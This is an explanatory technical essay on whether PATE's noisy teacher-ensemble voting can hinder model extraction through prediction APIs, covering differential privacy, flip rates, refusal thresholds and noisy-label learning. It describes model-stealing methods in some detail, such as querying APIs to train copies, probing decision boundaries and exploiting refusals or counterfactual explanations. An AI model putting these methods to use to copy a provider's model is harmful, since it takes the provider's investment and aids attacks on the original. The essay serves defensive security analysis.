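# Noisy teacher-ensemble voting (PATE) as a defence against model extraction through an API

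## Copying a model through its API, and what PATE was built to do

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for learning from sensitive records, such as medical histories, while hiding the influence of any single record. A provider trains many models on separate parts of the data, has them vote on each query, adds random noise to the vote counts and returns only the winning class. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE to protect the people whose records are in the training set.

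In model extraction, a user of a prediction service sends inputs to a deployed model, keeps the answers and trains a copy on them. PATE's noisy votes might also hamper this user, since they carry less detail than ordinary answers and are sometimes wrong. But researchers have mostly treated model extraction and training-data privacy as separate problems. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, lists model stealing among the threats and describes PATE separately, as a way to keep training data confidential. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) likewise treats extraction as a distinct threat, aimed at a model's capabilities rather than its training data.

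### How an extractor builds a copy

Here, an API (application programming interface) lets a customer send inputs to a model on the provider's server and get answers back without seeing the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that hiding the parameters gives little protection. In their attack, the extractor sends inputs, records the answers, and uses these pairs to build a model that behaves like the original. The extractor doesn't need to break into the server, because any ordinary customer could send the same queries.

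Some models are so simple that the extractor can solve for their parameters directly. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of d input features into a probability and has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each precise probability from the API supplies one equation, so d + 1 random queries are very likely to be enough. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They also copied a decision tree on BigML with 1,150 queries, using the returned confidence scores to tell the tree's branches apart. They had trained both target models themselves, and the copies matched the targets on every input tested. At the time, Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand predictions.

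Solving equations seldom recovers a large neural network, so the extractor usually has to train a copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) assume that the extractor collects unlabelled public inputs and has the deployed model label them. In the case they study, the extractor uses a public collection of 1.3 million images, while the owner trained the target model on a billion labelled ones. Extraction is attractive because the owner spent a great deal on gathering data and finding a good design, while the extractor pays only for queries and one round of training.

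Some attackers copy a model to avoid query charges, and others do it to help them attack the original. Someone with a copy of a spam filter or fraud detector can study it at leisure and work out how to get past the original. A copy can also help an attacker infer things about the original's training data, since many such attacks work better with access to the model's parameters.

### Distillation, and the two kinds of answer

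Extraction trains the copy by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* because a large model, or an ensemble of models whose predictions are averaged, is often accurate but too expensive to run for many users. Distillation moves most of the ability of the large model or ensemble into a single small model. An extractor follows the same procedure without the owner's consent.

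How well copying works depends partly on the form of the answers. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a fox to a classifier with three classes. A soft label is a score for every class, perhaps fox 0.70, dog 0.25, cat 0.05. A hard label is the winning class alone, "fox". (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same terms.) The scores for the losing classes carry information about how the model generalises. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot.

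Their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show how much a copy can gain from such scores. A small network trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting made 146 errors on the test digits. When the researchers also trained it to match a larger network's soft labels, with no other change, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. They then left every example of the digit 3 out of the distillation data. After they corrected the small network's bias against that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the scores attached to other digits. An extractor can therefore use soft labels to learn something about classes it has never sampled. PATE returns hard labels, so it would deny an extractor this information even without adding noise.

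There are also two standards for judging the result. Write f for the deployed model, C for the copy, x for an input and y for its true class. In the definitions of Jagielski and colleagues:

task accuracy = Pr[C(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[C(x) = f(x)]

The probabilities are calculated over inputs from a chosen distribution, usually the kind of input the model receives in practice. If the deployed model gets 90 of 100 images right, a copy that reproduces all 100 of its answers has a fidelity of 100% and a task accuracy of 90%. A copy that gets all 100 images right has a fidelity of 90% and a task accuracy of 100%. Someone who wants a free substitute for the service cares about task accuracy, while someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, because they are looking for the original's mistakes.

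### PATE in outline

The provider splits the private dataset into parts so that each record is in exactly one part. It trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part, using any learning method that suits the data. When a query arrives, each teacher predicts a class, and the vote histogram shows how many teachers predicted each class.

Suppose 250 teachers vote on the fox photograph, with 180 choosing fox, 55 dog and 15 cat. Each person's record was used to train only one teacher, so changing that record can change at most one vote, and fox still wins. But if the counts were 118 for fox and 117 for dog, one changed vote could change the answer, and an observer might then learn something about that record. The provider therefore adds random noise to every count before picking the largest, a step known as noisy max. An observer who sees an unexpected answer cannot tell whether a record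 or the noise produced it.

In the original design, the public never queries the teachers. The provider takes a set of public, unlabelled inputs, obtains the teachers' noisy votes for some of them, and trains another model, the student, on the results. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that this step is added because voting protects the private records from someone who sees only the ensemble's predictions, but the teachers' parameters derive directly from those records and could leak them if exposed. The student learns from the teachers only through their votes, so after training it the provider can discard the teachers and whatever they have memorised.

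### The guarantee that PATE gives

The formal standard behind PATE is differential privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each person in a dataset that taking part will not affect them, whatever other information is available. They give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen even if he had not taken part, so on this view the study did not violate his privacy. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution but not the general finding. This matters for extraction because general findings, such as what distinguishes a fox from a dog, are what an attacker needs to copy a model.

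The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are adjacent. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Switching from one dataset to its neighbour can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome that has a 20% chance on one dataset has at most a 22.1% chance on the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The added δ is a margin for failure. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, advise keeping it well below one divided by the number of records.

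Adjacency determines which pairs of inputs the guarantee makes hard to tell apart. Fioretto and colleagues give two common versions, in which adjacent datasets differ either by adding or removing one record or by replacing one record with another. In PATE, adjacent datasets differ by one training example. The guarantee therefore concerns single records and does not address whether an outsider can work out the behaviour of the whole model.

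Two properties of the definition recur wherever PATE answers queries. One is composition, which means that privacy losses add up. If one answer is ε₁-private and a second, computed from the same data, is ε₂-private, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. At a noise setting that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016, each vote has an ε of 0.1, so a hundred votes add up to 10. A tighter theorem lowers that total to about 5.8, with δ = 10⁻⁵, but a thousand votes still come to about 26, with δ = 10⁻⁶, which is a very weak guarantee. Their final figures are lower because they also accounted for how strongly the teachers agreed. A provider who wants a meaningful guarantee has to fix a total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. A 2025 lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describes the simplest way to divide the budget, which is to give each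 of k queries ε/k. The more queries there are, the smaller each one's share and the less accurate its answer.

The other property is immunity to post-processing. Once an output is private, no further computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless that computation uses the private data again. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) counts this among the main reasons to prefer differential privacy to measures that rest on currently known attacks. The student is safe to release for the same reason, because it is trained on noisy labels that are already private. This also applies to a copy that an extractor trains on those labels, so the guarantee would still fully protect the people in the training data but would not prevent the provider's model from being copied.

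### Serving the student or serving the ensemble

Whether an API user's answers contain fresh noise depends on which part of PATE the provider puts online. The standard choice is the student, which Papernot and colleagues deploy "in lieu of the teacher ensemble". All the noise went into the student's training labels, so its answers contain no fresh noise. They also use no privacy budget, however many there are, and the provider can return full scores. An extractor therefore faces an ordinary classifier. The original paper allows for extraction, since its guarantee holds even if an adversary reverse-engineers the student or the provider publishes it.

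The alternative is to keep the teachers running and give every user a noisy vote. In this form of private prediction, the provider protects the answers instead of releasing a model that is already private. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) sets out the choice for a company that offers a model as a service, with a guarantee that covers a stated number of predictions. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) describes a general procedure in which the provider splits the data, trains a teacher on each part, selects some of the teachers for each query, and combines their predictions into a histogram with a set level of noise. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), PATE's developers Papernot, Song and colleagues call the noisy ensemble "a differentially private API" because the privacy cost of each answer is known, and add that it cannot serve an unlimited number of queries.

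Any case for PATE as a defence against extraction has to be a case for serving the ensemble itself, because only then is noise added to the answers an extractor receives. Serving the ensemble also changes what fidelity means. The ensemble may label the same input differently on different occasions, so the natural comparison for a copy is the true winner of the vote. Services are not commonly run this way. Every query requires running many models, which is the computation distillation was meant to avoid, and the privacy budget eventually runs out. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) reports that private prediction has seen limited adoption and often performs worse than releasing a privately trained model.

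### Answers meant for training

The more basic difficulty is that PATE's designers wanted its answers to be good training material. A student learns from public inputs and the ensemble's votes on them. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the extractor also starts with public inputs and asks the deployed model to label them. In their discussion of related work, Papernot and colleagues note that choosing queries well for a student resembles model stealing, where someone also tries to learn a model from limited access to a teacher.

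Much of the effort in PATE research has gone into making each vote more useful. The 2016 paper explored several ways to train a student on fewer labels, including active learning, which selects the most informative inputs to label, and semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled inputs. An extractor can use the same methods. The 2018 version declines to answer when the teachers lack a clear consensus, because those answers cause the most privacy loss and are the most likely to be wrong. When the teachers agree, the answer causes little privacy loss and is probably correct. This helps the student, but a defender would want the opposite, since the answers PATE can release with the least privacy loss are also the ones that would best train a copy.

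In recent work by Zhu and colleagues with a different privacy method, strong privacy for the training records also did not stop the labels from training a good model. Their method, PAC privacy, sets the noise according to how much a prediction varies across possible training sets. They collected 210,000 private labels for public images and deliberately distilled them into a model that anyone may query without limit. The model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image benchmark. Over the whole set of labels, the chance of correctly guessing whether a given record was in the training data stayed below 50.49%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

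The provider chooses the noise and the number of votes so that its student will learn, but it has no reason to help an extractor do the same. It could add more noise than a student could tolerate, or close the API sooner, but ordinary customers would then get the same unreliable labels and face the same cut-off.

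## How the noisy vote produces an answer

The reliability of PATE's labels depends on how much noise the provider adds to each class's vote count and how far the leading class is ahead. This lead varies greatly between inputs, so noise that doesn't affect the label of one image can change the label of another.

### One query, step by step

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows thirty vote histograms from ensembles of 250 teachers. Half of the histograms are for handwritten digits from MNIST, including one image that nearly all the teachers classified as a 7.

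When a customer sends this image, each teacher predicts a digit and the provider counts the predictions: 214 for 7, eight for 3, seven for 1, and 21 scattered over the other digits. The provider then draws a random number for each of the ten digits and adds it to that digit's count. If the draws are −31 for 7 and +52 for 3, their noisy counts are 183 and 60, and 7 still wins unless another digit's draw is extremely large. The customer receives the label "7" and sees neither the votes nor the noise.

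If the customer sends the same image again, the teachers vote as before, but the provider draws new noise. The provider adds noise to every class's vote count, including those with no votes, so the API can in principle return any label.

### Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

The two main versions of PATE draw their random numbers from different distributions. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used the Laplace distribution, in a rule that goes by the name LNMax:

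answer(x) = the class j with the largest n_j(x) + Lap(b)

Here n_j(x) is the number of teachers that choose class j for input x, and b sets the size of the noise. In their main experiments b was 20 votes. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues switched to Gaussian noise and named the new rule GNMax:

answer(x) = the class j with the largest n_j(x) + N(0, σ²)

The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise, in votes. Laplace and Gaussian noise are both symmetric around zero, but Gaussian noise produces extreme values less often. For a draw z, the Laplace density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the Laplace scale parameter. The Gaussian density is proportional to e^(−z²/2σ²), which shrinks far faster once z is several times σ. A class with few votes needs an extreme draw to win, so it rarely wins under Gaussian noise.

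By the worst-case formulas in the two papers, Laplace noise with b = 20 and Gaussian noise with σ of about 14 protect a training record equally well. If a label is 60 votes behind the leader, the Laplace noise puts it ahead 6.2% of the time and the Gaussian noise 0.13% of the time. If it is only 18 votes behind, the relative difference is smaller, 29% against 18%.

Gaussian noise's advantage grows with the number of classes, because each extra class is another rival that an unusually large noise value could push into the lead. Papernot and colleagues wanted to use PATE on Glyph, a collection of 65 million images of printed characters in 150 classes. If a leader is 160 votes ahead of each of 149 rivals, their separate chances of overtaking it add up to about 12.5% with the Laplace noise above and to practically nothing with the Gaussian. In their test on Glyph with 1,000 teachers, GNMax gave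 stronger privacy than LNMax at any given label accuracy.

Laplace noise has a heavier tail than Gaussian noise because it meets a stricter privacy standard, under which changing one vote never multiplies the probability of any outcome, however extreme, by more than a fixed factor. The usual analysis of Gaussian noise allows rare exceptions, which the δ in the privacy guarantee covers. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) shows that noisy max with Gaussian noise does not need this allowance if the counts have known limits, as vote counts do. Its analysis also gives tighter privacy bounds when the privacy requirement is strict and data is scarce.

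### When the noise changes the answer

The flip rate is the probability that noise makes the returned label differ from the true winner of the vote. To bound it, Papernot and colleagues consider one rival at a time. A rival overtakes the leader when its draw exceeds the leader's draw by more than the margin between them. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance of this is ½ erfc(margin / 2σ). The complementary error function, erfc, measures how much of a bell curve lies beyond a given point. Adding up the chances for all the rivals gives

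flip rate ≤ ½ Σ erfc(margin / 2σ)

where the sum runs over every class except the leader. It double-counts the cases in which several rivals overtake the leader at once, so the true flip rate can be lower.

The table shows the formula's results for four of the MNIST histograms that Wang and colleagues print. It uses σ = 40, as Papernot and colleagues did for this ensemble in 2018.

| Votes for the leader | Votes for the runner-up | Chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader | Bound on the flip rate |
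|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | 8 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 183 | 17 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 144 | 38 | 3% | 10% |
| 117 | 99 | 37.5% | 56% |

The top row shows the image of the 7, which gets a wrong label about once in a thousand queries. In the bottom row, 117 teachers vote for 2 and 99 vote for 3. The double-counting is substantial in this case, and an exact calculation gives a flip rate of about 40%. Most of the wrong labels are "3", the other plausible digit.

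Votes as close as this seem to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues sorted 9,000 MNIST histograms by the number of votes for the leading label, divided them into three equal groups and drew five from each. The 117–99 split was the closest of the fifteen, and the other four from the bottom group all had margins above 100 votes. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, all five histograms from the top group were unanimous. At σ = 40, a unanimous vote of 250 teachers yields the wrong label less than once in 20,000 queries.

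The noise therefore changes the answer almost only on inputs where the teachers disagree. An extractor that sends easily recognised images gets nearly the same labels as it would without noise. If it instead searches for the boundary between two classes by sending the inputs its copy is least certain about, the labels are much less reliable, though repeated queries can recover some of the lost information.

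The Gaussian advantage is also smaller than one example in the 2018 paper suggests. Papernot and colleagues put the flip rate at about 10⁻⁷ when the leader is 4σ ahead, but their bound gives about 0.2% for each rival at that distance. They also used much of the gain to strengthen privacy. The worst-case privacy loss per answer is about an eighth as large with Gaussian noise at σ = 40 as with Laplace noise at b = 20, while the bound on the flip rate for the image of the 7 is almost the same.

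A provider could add enough noise to mislabel clear images too. For the image of the 7, σ would have to rise from 40 to about 65 before the bound reached even 10%. At that noise level, errors would still be much rarer on clear images than on contested ones.

Larger ensembles make the noise matter less. With 250 teachers and σ = 40, a single rival has at least a 1% chance of overtaking the leader whenever the margin is below about 132 votes, or 53% of the ensemble. For Glyph, Papernot and colleagues used 5,000 teachers and σ = 100, which lowers that threshold to less than 7% of the ensemble, or about 329 votes. With more teachers, a provider can protect individual records using less noise relative to the number of votes. This helps privacy and accuracy but leaves fewer inputs on which an extractor would get a wrong label.

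### Declining to answer

In the 2018 version of PATE, the provider uses a rule called Confident-GNMax to decide whether to refuse a query. The provider adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold T. If it does, the provider runs GNMax with noise scale σ₂ and returns the winning label. Otherwise, the provider returns no label.

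The threshold test needs its own noise because a refusal also depends on the private data. This noise is usually much larger than the noise in the vote that follows. Every query incurs the test's privacy loss, even if it is refused, so Papernot and colleagues keep that loss low by making σ₁ large. They suggest looking for thresholds between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers.

This much noise makes the test a crude filter in a small ensemble. For MNIST the settings were T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these settings, even a unanimous vote fails more than a third of the time. The image with 214 votes for 7 passes about 54% of the time, and the one with the 117–99 split passes about 29% of the time.

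With 5,000 teachers, the filter can better separate strong agreement from weak. At T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500, one of the settings that Papernot and colleagues tried on Glyph, a unanimous vote passes about 84% of the time and a leader with 2,500 votes passes about 25% of the time. Raising T to 5,000 cuts the pass rate for the 2,500-vote leader to about 5%, but also rejects half of the unanimous votes. Their main Glyph experiment used a much looser test, with T = 1,000 and σ₁ = 500, under which the ensemble answered 10,762 of 12,000 queries.

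Because of refusals, an extractor gets no labels for some inputs near the decision boundary, where the deployed model switches from one class to another. The extractor has to guess where the boundary lies there. This mainly limits the copy's fidelity to the deployed model, since two models that agree on clear inputs can still have different boundaries. The loss of task accuracy is probably smaller, because the teachers' majority is often wrong on these inputs.

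A refusal also gives the attacker information, because it suggests that the teachers disagree and so the input may be near a boundary. At the MNIST settings this is weak evidence, because the provider refuses the clear image 46% of the time and the contested one 71% of the time. It is much stronger evidence in the larger ensemble with T = 3,500, where the provider refuses 16% of the time when the vote is unanimous and 75% of the time when the leading class has 2,500 votes.

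Refusals do little harm to the training of the provider's own student, since the provider can replace an unanswered input with another from its public pool. But an ordinary customer usually wants an answer about one particular input, such as a scan or a loan application. Difficult inputs are the most likely to go unanswered, and the customer may have had the most reason to consult the service about those. In a small ensemble, many easy inputs go unanswered too.

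Papernot and colleagues describe another version, Interactive-GNMax, in which the student first submits its own predictions. The provider answers from the vote when a noisy test shows that the teachers disagree with the student. This saves privacy budget during training, but on a public API an extractor could submit its copy's predictions and learn where the copy was wrong, so a provider worried about extraction would have good reason not to offer it.

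### What it costs to serve the ensemble

PATE loses accuracy before it adds any noise, because each teacher learns from only a fraction of the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an ensemble of 250 leaves each teacher with 240. Papernot and colleagues measured the effect in 2016, using Laplace noise with b = 20:

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 99.18% | 92.8% |
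| Average single teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.18% | 87.79% |

Voting corrects many of the individual teachers' errors, but on MNIST the ensemble would still give customers about eight times as many wrong answers as the single model. Most of this loss probably comes from the teachers' small training sets rather than from the noise. The average gap between the two leading classes was more than 60% of the teachers, or 150 votes, and with a gap of that size the Laplace noise puts a given rival class ahead only about 0.13% of the time. The provider can recover much of the lost accuracy by training a student model on these votes, but customers who query the ensemble directly still get the less accurate answers.

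Using fewer teachers would give each one more data, but the noise would then often decide the outcome of the vote. If ten teachers all choose the correct digit out of ten and σ is 40, the noisy vote returns that digit only about 14% of the time, hardly better than a random guess. Papernot and colleagues tried ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers and concluded that the number has to be large to compensate for the noise. But beyond some point, each teacher has too little data to be accurate.

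The amount of computation also grows with the ensemble. On Glyph, each of the 5,000 teachers was a 32-layer neural network trained for 40,000 steps, and answering one customer query would take 5,000 predictions. A provider can use smaller teachers or run them in parallel, but it still has to train and maintain thousands of models to return a single label.

Many providers have one large model and no ensemble. To use PATE as designed, they would have to divide their training data and train every teacher from scratch. With 250 teachers, each would see 0.4% of the data, and whatever the large model learned from the whole dataset would be lost.

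Distilling the existing model into several smaller ones would take less compute, but every training record could influence each smaller model. Changing one record might then change many votes, so PATE's privacy guarantee would no longer hold. A provider who cares only about extraction might accept that, but would still need many distilled models that disagree often enough for the noise to affect more than a few answers.

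### Whether an ensemble is harder to copy

Even without the noise, an ensemble might resist extraction because it combines many models. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this in 2016 but had not tested it. They suspected that an extractor would obtain only a fairly coarse approximation of an ensemble such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Research on distillation supports the conjecture for fidelity but not for task accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained single networks to imitate ensembles of three and five image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. More distillation data improved both accuracy and agreement with the ensemble, but the single network still often gave different predictions. Making it larger did little to increase agreement. These networks learned from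 the ensemble's soft labels without added noise, which gave them more information than an extractor would get from PATE.

However, the cause does not seem to be specific to ensembles. Stanton and colleagues found the same low agreement when they distilled one network into another of identical design, and they attribute much of it to the difficulty of the training problem. On an easier task, with a small network and MNIST digits, agreement exceeded 99%. They also mention early work that compressed ensembles of thousands of simple models into a single shallow network that matched or beat the ensemble.

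*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that some ensembles can be copied perfectly. It studies services that return a counterfactual explanation with each prediction. This explanation is the closest input that would have received a different prediction. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, can see from it what would have had to change. Each explanation also reveals a point on the decision boundary.

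Their attack queries the centre of a region and uses the explanation to split the region in two, then repeats this until no region contains a boundary. The resulting decision tree gives the same prediction as the original model on every input. In tests on random forests for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the number of queries grew more slowly than the forest, because large forests contain redundant trees.

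So having many components does not by itself limit an extractor to a coarse approximation. But the attack requires exact counterfactual explanations and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. A served PATE ensemble meets neither requirement, so Khouna and colleagues leave the conjecture open for label-only services.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats defences that deliberately use ensembles as a separate class. In one of these, the Ensemble of Diverse Models, members learn to give dissimilar predictions for inputs unlike the training data. An extractor who relies on such inputs then sees abrupt changes in predictions that are hard to imitate. PATE's teachers, by contrast, all learn the same task in the ordinary way, and the method works best when they agree.

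In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that does not rely on the extractor sending unusual inputs. They distilled one image classifier into three networks of different designs, training each to stay accurate while making its outputs hard for a simulated extractor to learn. The service averages the three networks' scores. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy for ordinary users was 95.5%, against 94.9% for the undefended model.

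The extractors that attacked the service had no real images and generated their own queries. When the service returned soft labels, the defence lowered the copies' accuracy by 35 to 47 percentage points, depending on the copy's design. For one design, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 40.7%. When the service returned hard labels, the defence lowered accuracy by only 8 to 14 points, and the same design still reached 71.0%.

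Cheng and colleagues also found that copying a single defended network worked best when the copy had the same design, so they mixed designs in their ensemble. In the PATE experiments on images, the teachers for each task shared one design. A provider could use several designs, since PATE allows any kind of teacher. But PATE returns only hard labels, and the defence Cheng and colleagues tested had much less effect in that setting.

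## What a copy learns from noisily voted labels

PATE's experiments give a first estimate of how good a copy of a served ensemble could be, because PATE's student learns from unlabelled inputs and noisy hard labels, as an extractor's copy would.

### The student as a copy

In 2018 Papernot and colleagues trained students on four datasets. MNIST and SVHN each had 250 neural networks as teachers, and Glyph had 5,000. Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, had 250 random forests. For each dataset the researchers took examples that no teacher had trained on, sent some to the ensemble as queries and kept others to test the student. The ensemble used Confident-GNMax, so it refused some queries.

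| Dataset | Classes | Answers used | Student's task accuracy | One model trained on all the private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 286 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 10 | 3,098 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | 2 | 524 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | 150 | 10,762 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

On three of the four tasks, the student came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on all the private data. It needed fewer than 300 answers for MNIST, whose private training set has 60,000 labelled images.

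The last column is a demanding comparison, because a customer of a served ensemble would get the ensemble's answers, not the single model's. At the 2016 settings, the ensemble's noisy vote was 93.18% accurate on MNIST and 87.79% on SVHN. The 2018 students beat it by about five and four points. The best students of 2016 beat it too, with 98.1% on MNIST and 90.7% on SVHN, and Papernot and colleagues report that their students also outperformed the vote without noise. An extractor who did as well would have a better classifier than the one the provider was selling. The 2016 SVHN student reached 90.7% with 1,000 labels, but with 500 it reached only 82.7%, below the ensemble.

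A student can outperform its source partly because it also learns from unlabelled inputs. The 2016 MNIST student had 9,000 images, and the ensemble labelled as few as 100 of them. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so the student can group them largely without labels, then use the labels to identify the digit in each group. If those 100 labels were typical of the ensemble's answers, about seven were wrong, yet the student reached 98.0% accuracy. With 1,000 labels, it reached 98.1%.

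Refusals also help, because they remove many of the inputs most likely to get a wrong label. In some of their 2018 experiments, Papernot and colleagues compared students trained on private labels with students trained on the same number of non-private labels. The students trained on private labels were almost always better.

A student that corrects the ensemble's mistakes is a less faithful copy of it. If the MNIST student is right on 98.5% of digits and the ensemble on about 93%, the two must disagree on at least 5% of them, so the student's fidelity to the ensemble is at most about 95%.

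Papernot and colleagues warned that learning from unlabelled data, which works on images, might work less well on medical records, where people did not design the classes to look distinct. Their tests on tabular data suggest that a student, and so an extractor, can still learn well from labelled records alone. The Adult student was a random forest trained only on labelled records. They also trained a random forest to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. With 500 noisy labels, it reached 93.94% accuracy, against 93.81% for a forest trained on the whole private training set of about 34,000 records.

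Glyph is the exception, with a gap of almost seven points. More answers did little to close it. A model trained on 200,000 queries, nearly twenty times as many, still reached only 77%, and the extra labels should have helped more if random noise were the main obstacle. Papernot and colleagues blame the data, in which some classes are rare and at least a tenth of the images are mislabelled. Errors that most of the teachers share would have the same effect, because a copy can average out noise that changes from query to query but will learn a mistake that the ensemble makes consistently.

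These results probably overstate how well a real extractor would do. The students' unlabelled inputs came from the same source as the private data, and an attacker may not have inputs that match it so well. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for model extraction comes from the data the attacker already has, and that researchers should test attackers who have little or none. On MNIST, for example, anyone with 9,000 images of digits could label 100 of them by hand and would not need the API.

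The students also faced little noise, and a provider worried about extraction might add far more.

### Why random errors average out

Suppose an extractor sends photographs of foxes and dogs to a service with two classes, and noise reverses 30% of the labels. About 70% of the fox photographs are still labelled "fox". A model that has to treat similar photographs alike will fit these labels best by classifying all the fox photographs as foxes. Its predictions will differ from 30% of its training labels but still be correct for nearly every fox.

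Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples this takes. Their learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct. It sees examples whose labels are each reversed with probability η, and it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

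disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so its disagreement rate is η. The bad rule's rate is higher by d(1 − 2η). This gap shrinks as η grows, but it reaches zero only at η = 1/2, when each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

To tell two rates apart by counting, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to one over the square of the gap. This is why a pollster needs four times as many respondents to detect a lead half as large. It follows that a sample of

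m = 2 ln(2N/p) / (d²(1 − 2η)²)

examples is enough to find a rule with an error of at most d, except with probability p. Random label errors therefore multiply the number of examples by about 1/(1 − 2η)². Angluin and Laird mention a tighter bound, by Laird, that grows with 1/d instead of 1/d².

The provider gains little by keeping the noise level secret. Even the best rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the learner can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate it finds. Angluin and Laird show that the learner only needs to know that η is below one half to do this.

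The result assumes that there are two classes, that errors are independent, and that every input has the same error rate, which is below one half. It also assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and that the learner can find the rule that fits best. Finding the best-fitting rule can be computationally very hard. Angluin and Laird prove that the problem is NP-complete even for a simple family of logical formulas, which means that no fast general method is known.

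Neural networks have no such guarantee and can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, saw this when they copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google. In one test, the service deliberately gave wrong answers to 0.1% of queries so that its owner could later recognise a stolen copy. The copy reproduced 53% of the planted errors after three passes through the data and 87% after ten. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was still 76.8%, against 77.8% for a copy trained without planted errors. At an error rate of 30%, memorisation would probably do more damage, and the extractor would have to stop training early or otherwise limit overfitting.

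PATE meets most of the assumptions about the noise. It draws new noise for each query, so the errors are independent. With two classes, both vote counts get the same kind of noise, so the class with more votes is always more likely to win. The flip rate is therefore below one half for every input unless the vote is tied, however large the provider makes σ.

The exception is that PATE's flip rate varies from input to input. Angluin and Laird show how such variation can mislead a learner. In their example, 10% of the inputs get a wrong label 60% of the time and the rest get one 48% of the time. The average error rate is just under one half, but the rule that fits the labels best is wrong about the first group. This happens only because some inputs get the wrong label more than half the time. That never happens in a two-class PATE vote, so with enough labels the best-fitting rule still predicts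 the true winner of the vote.

### How much noise it would take

Take a service with two classes and 250 teachers, and an input on which they vote 225 to 25, a margin of 200. With only one rival class, the flip-rate bound from the previous section is exact:

flip rate = ½ erfc(200 / 2σ)

The table shows the noise scale needed for various flip rates and the resulting increase in the number of labels an extractor needs, calculated with Angluin and Laird's formula.

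| Flip rate | Noise scale σ, in votes | Labels needed, compared with almost no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 40 | 1 |
| 10% | 110 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 168 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 270 | 6 times |
| 40% | 560 | 25 times |
| 45% | 1,125 | 100 times |

The first row uses the 2018 noise setting for MNIST, where the noise flips such a label about once in 5,000 queries. The flip rate reaches 30% only when σ is larger than the number of teachers.

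The ordinary customer gets every one of these errors. At σ = 560, someone who submits a single medical scan gets the wrong answer two times in five, even though nine teachers in ten agreed on the right one. The extractor gets the same errors but doesn't depend on any one answer. If 1,000 almost noise-free labels would have been enough to train the copy, it now takes about 25,000. (A customer could also repeat a query and take the most common answer, but so could an extractor.)

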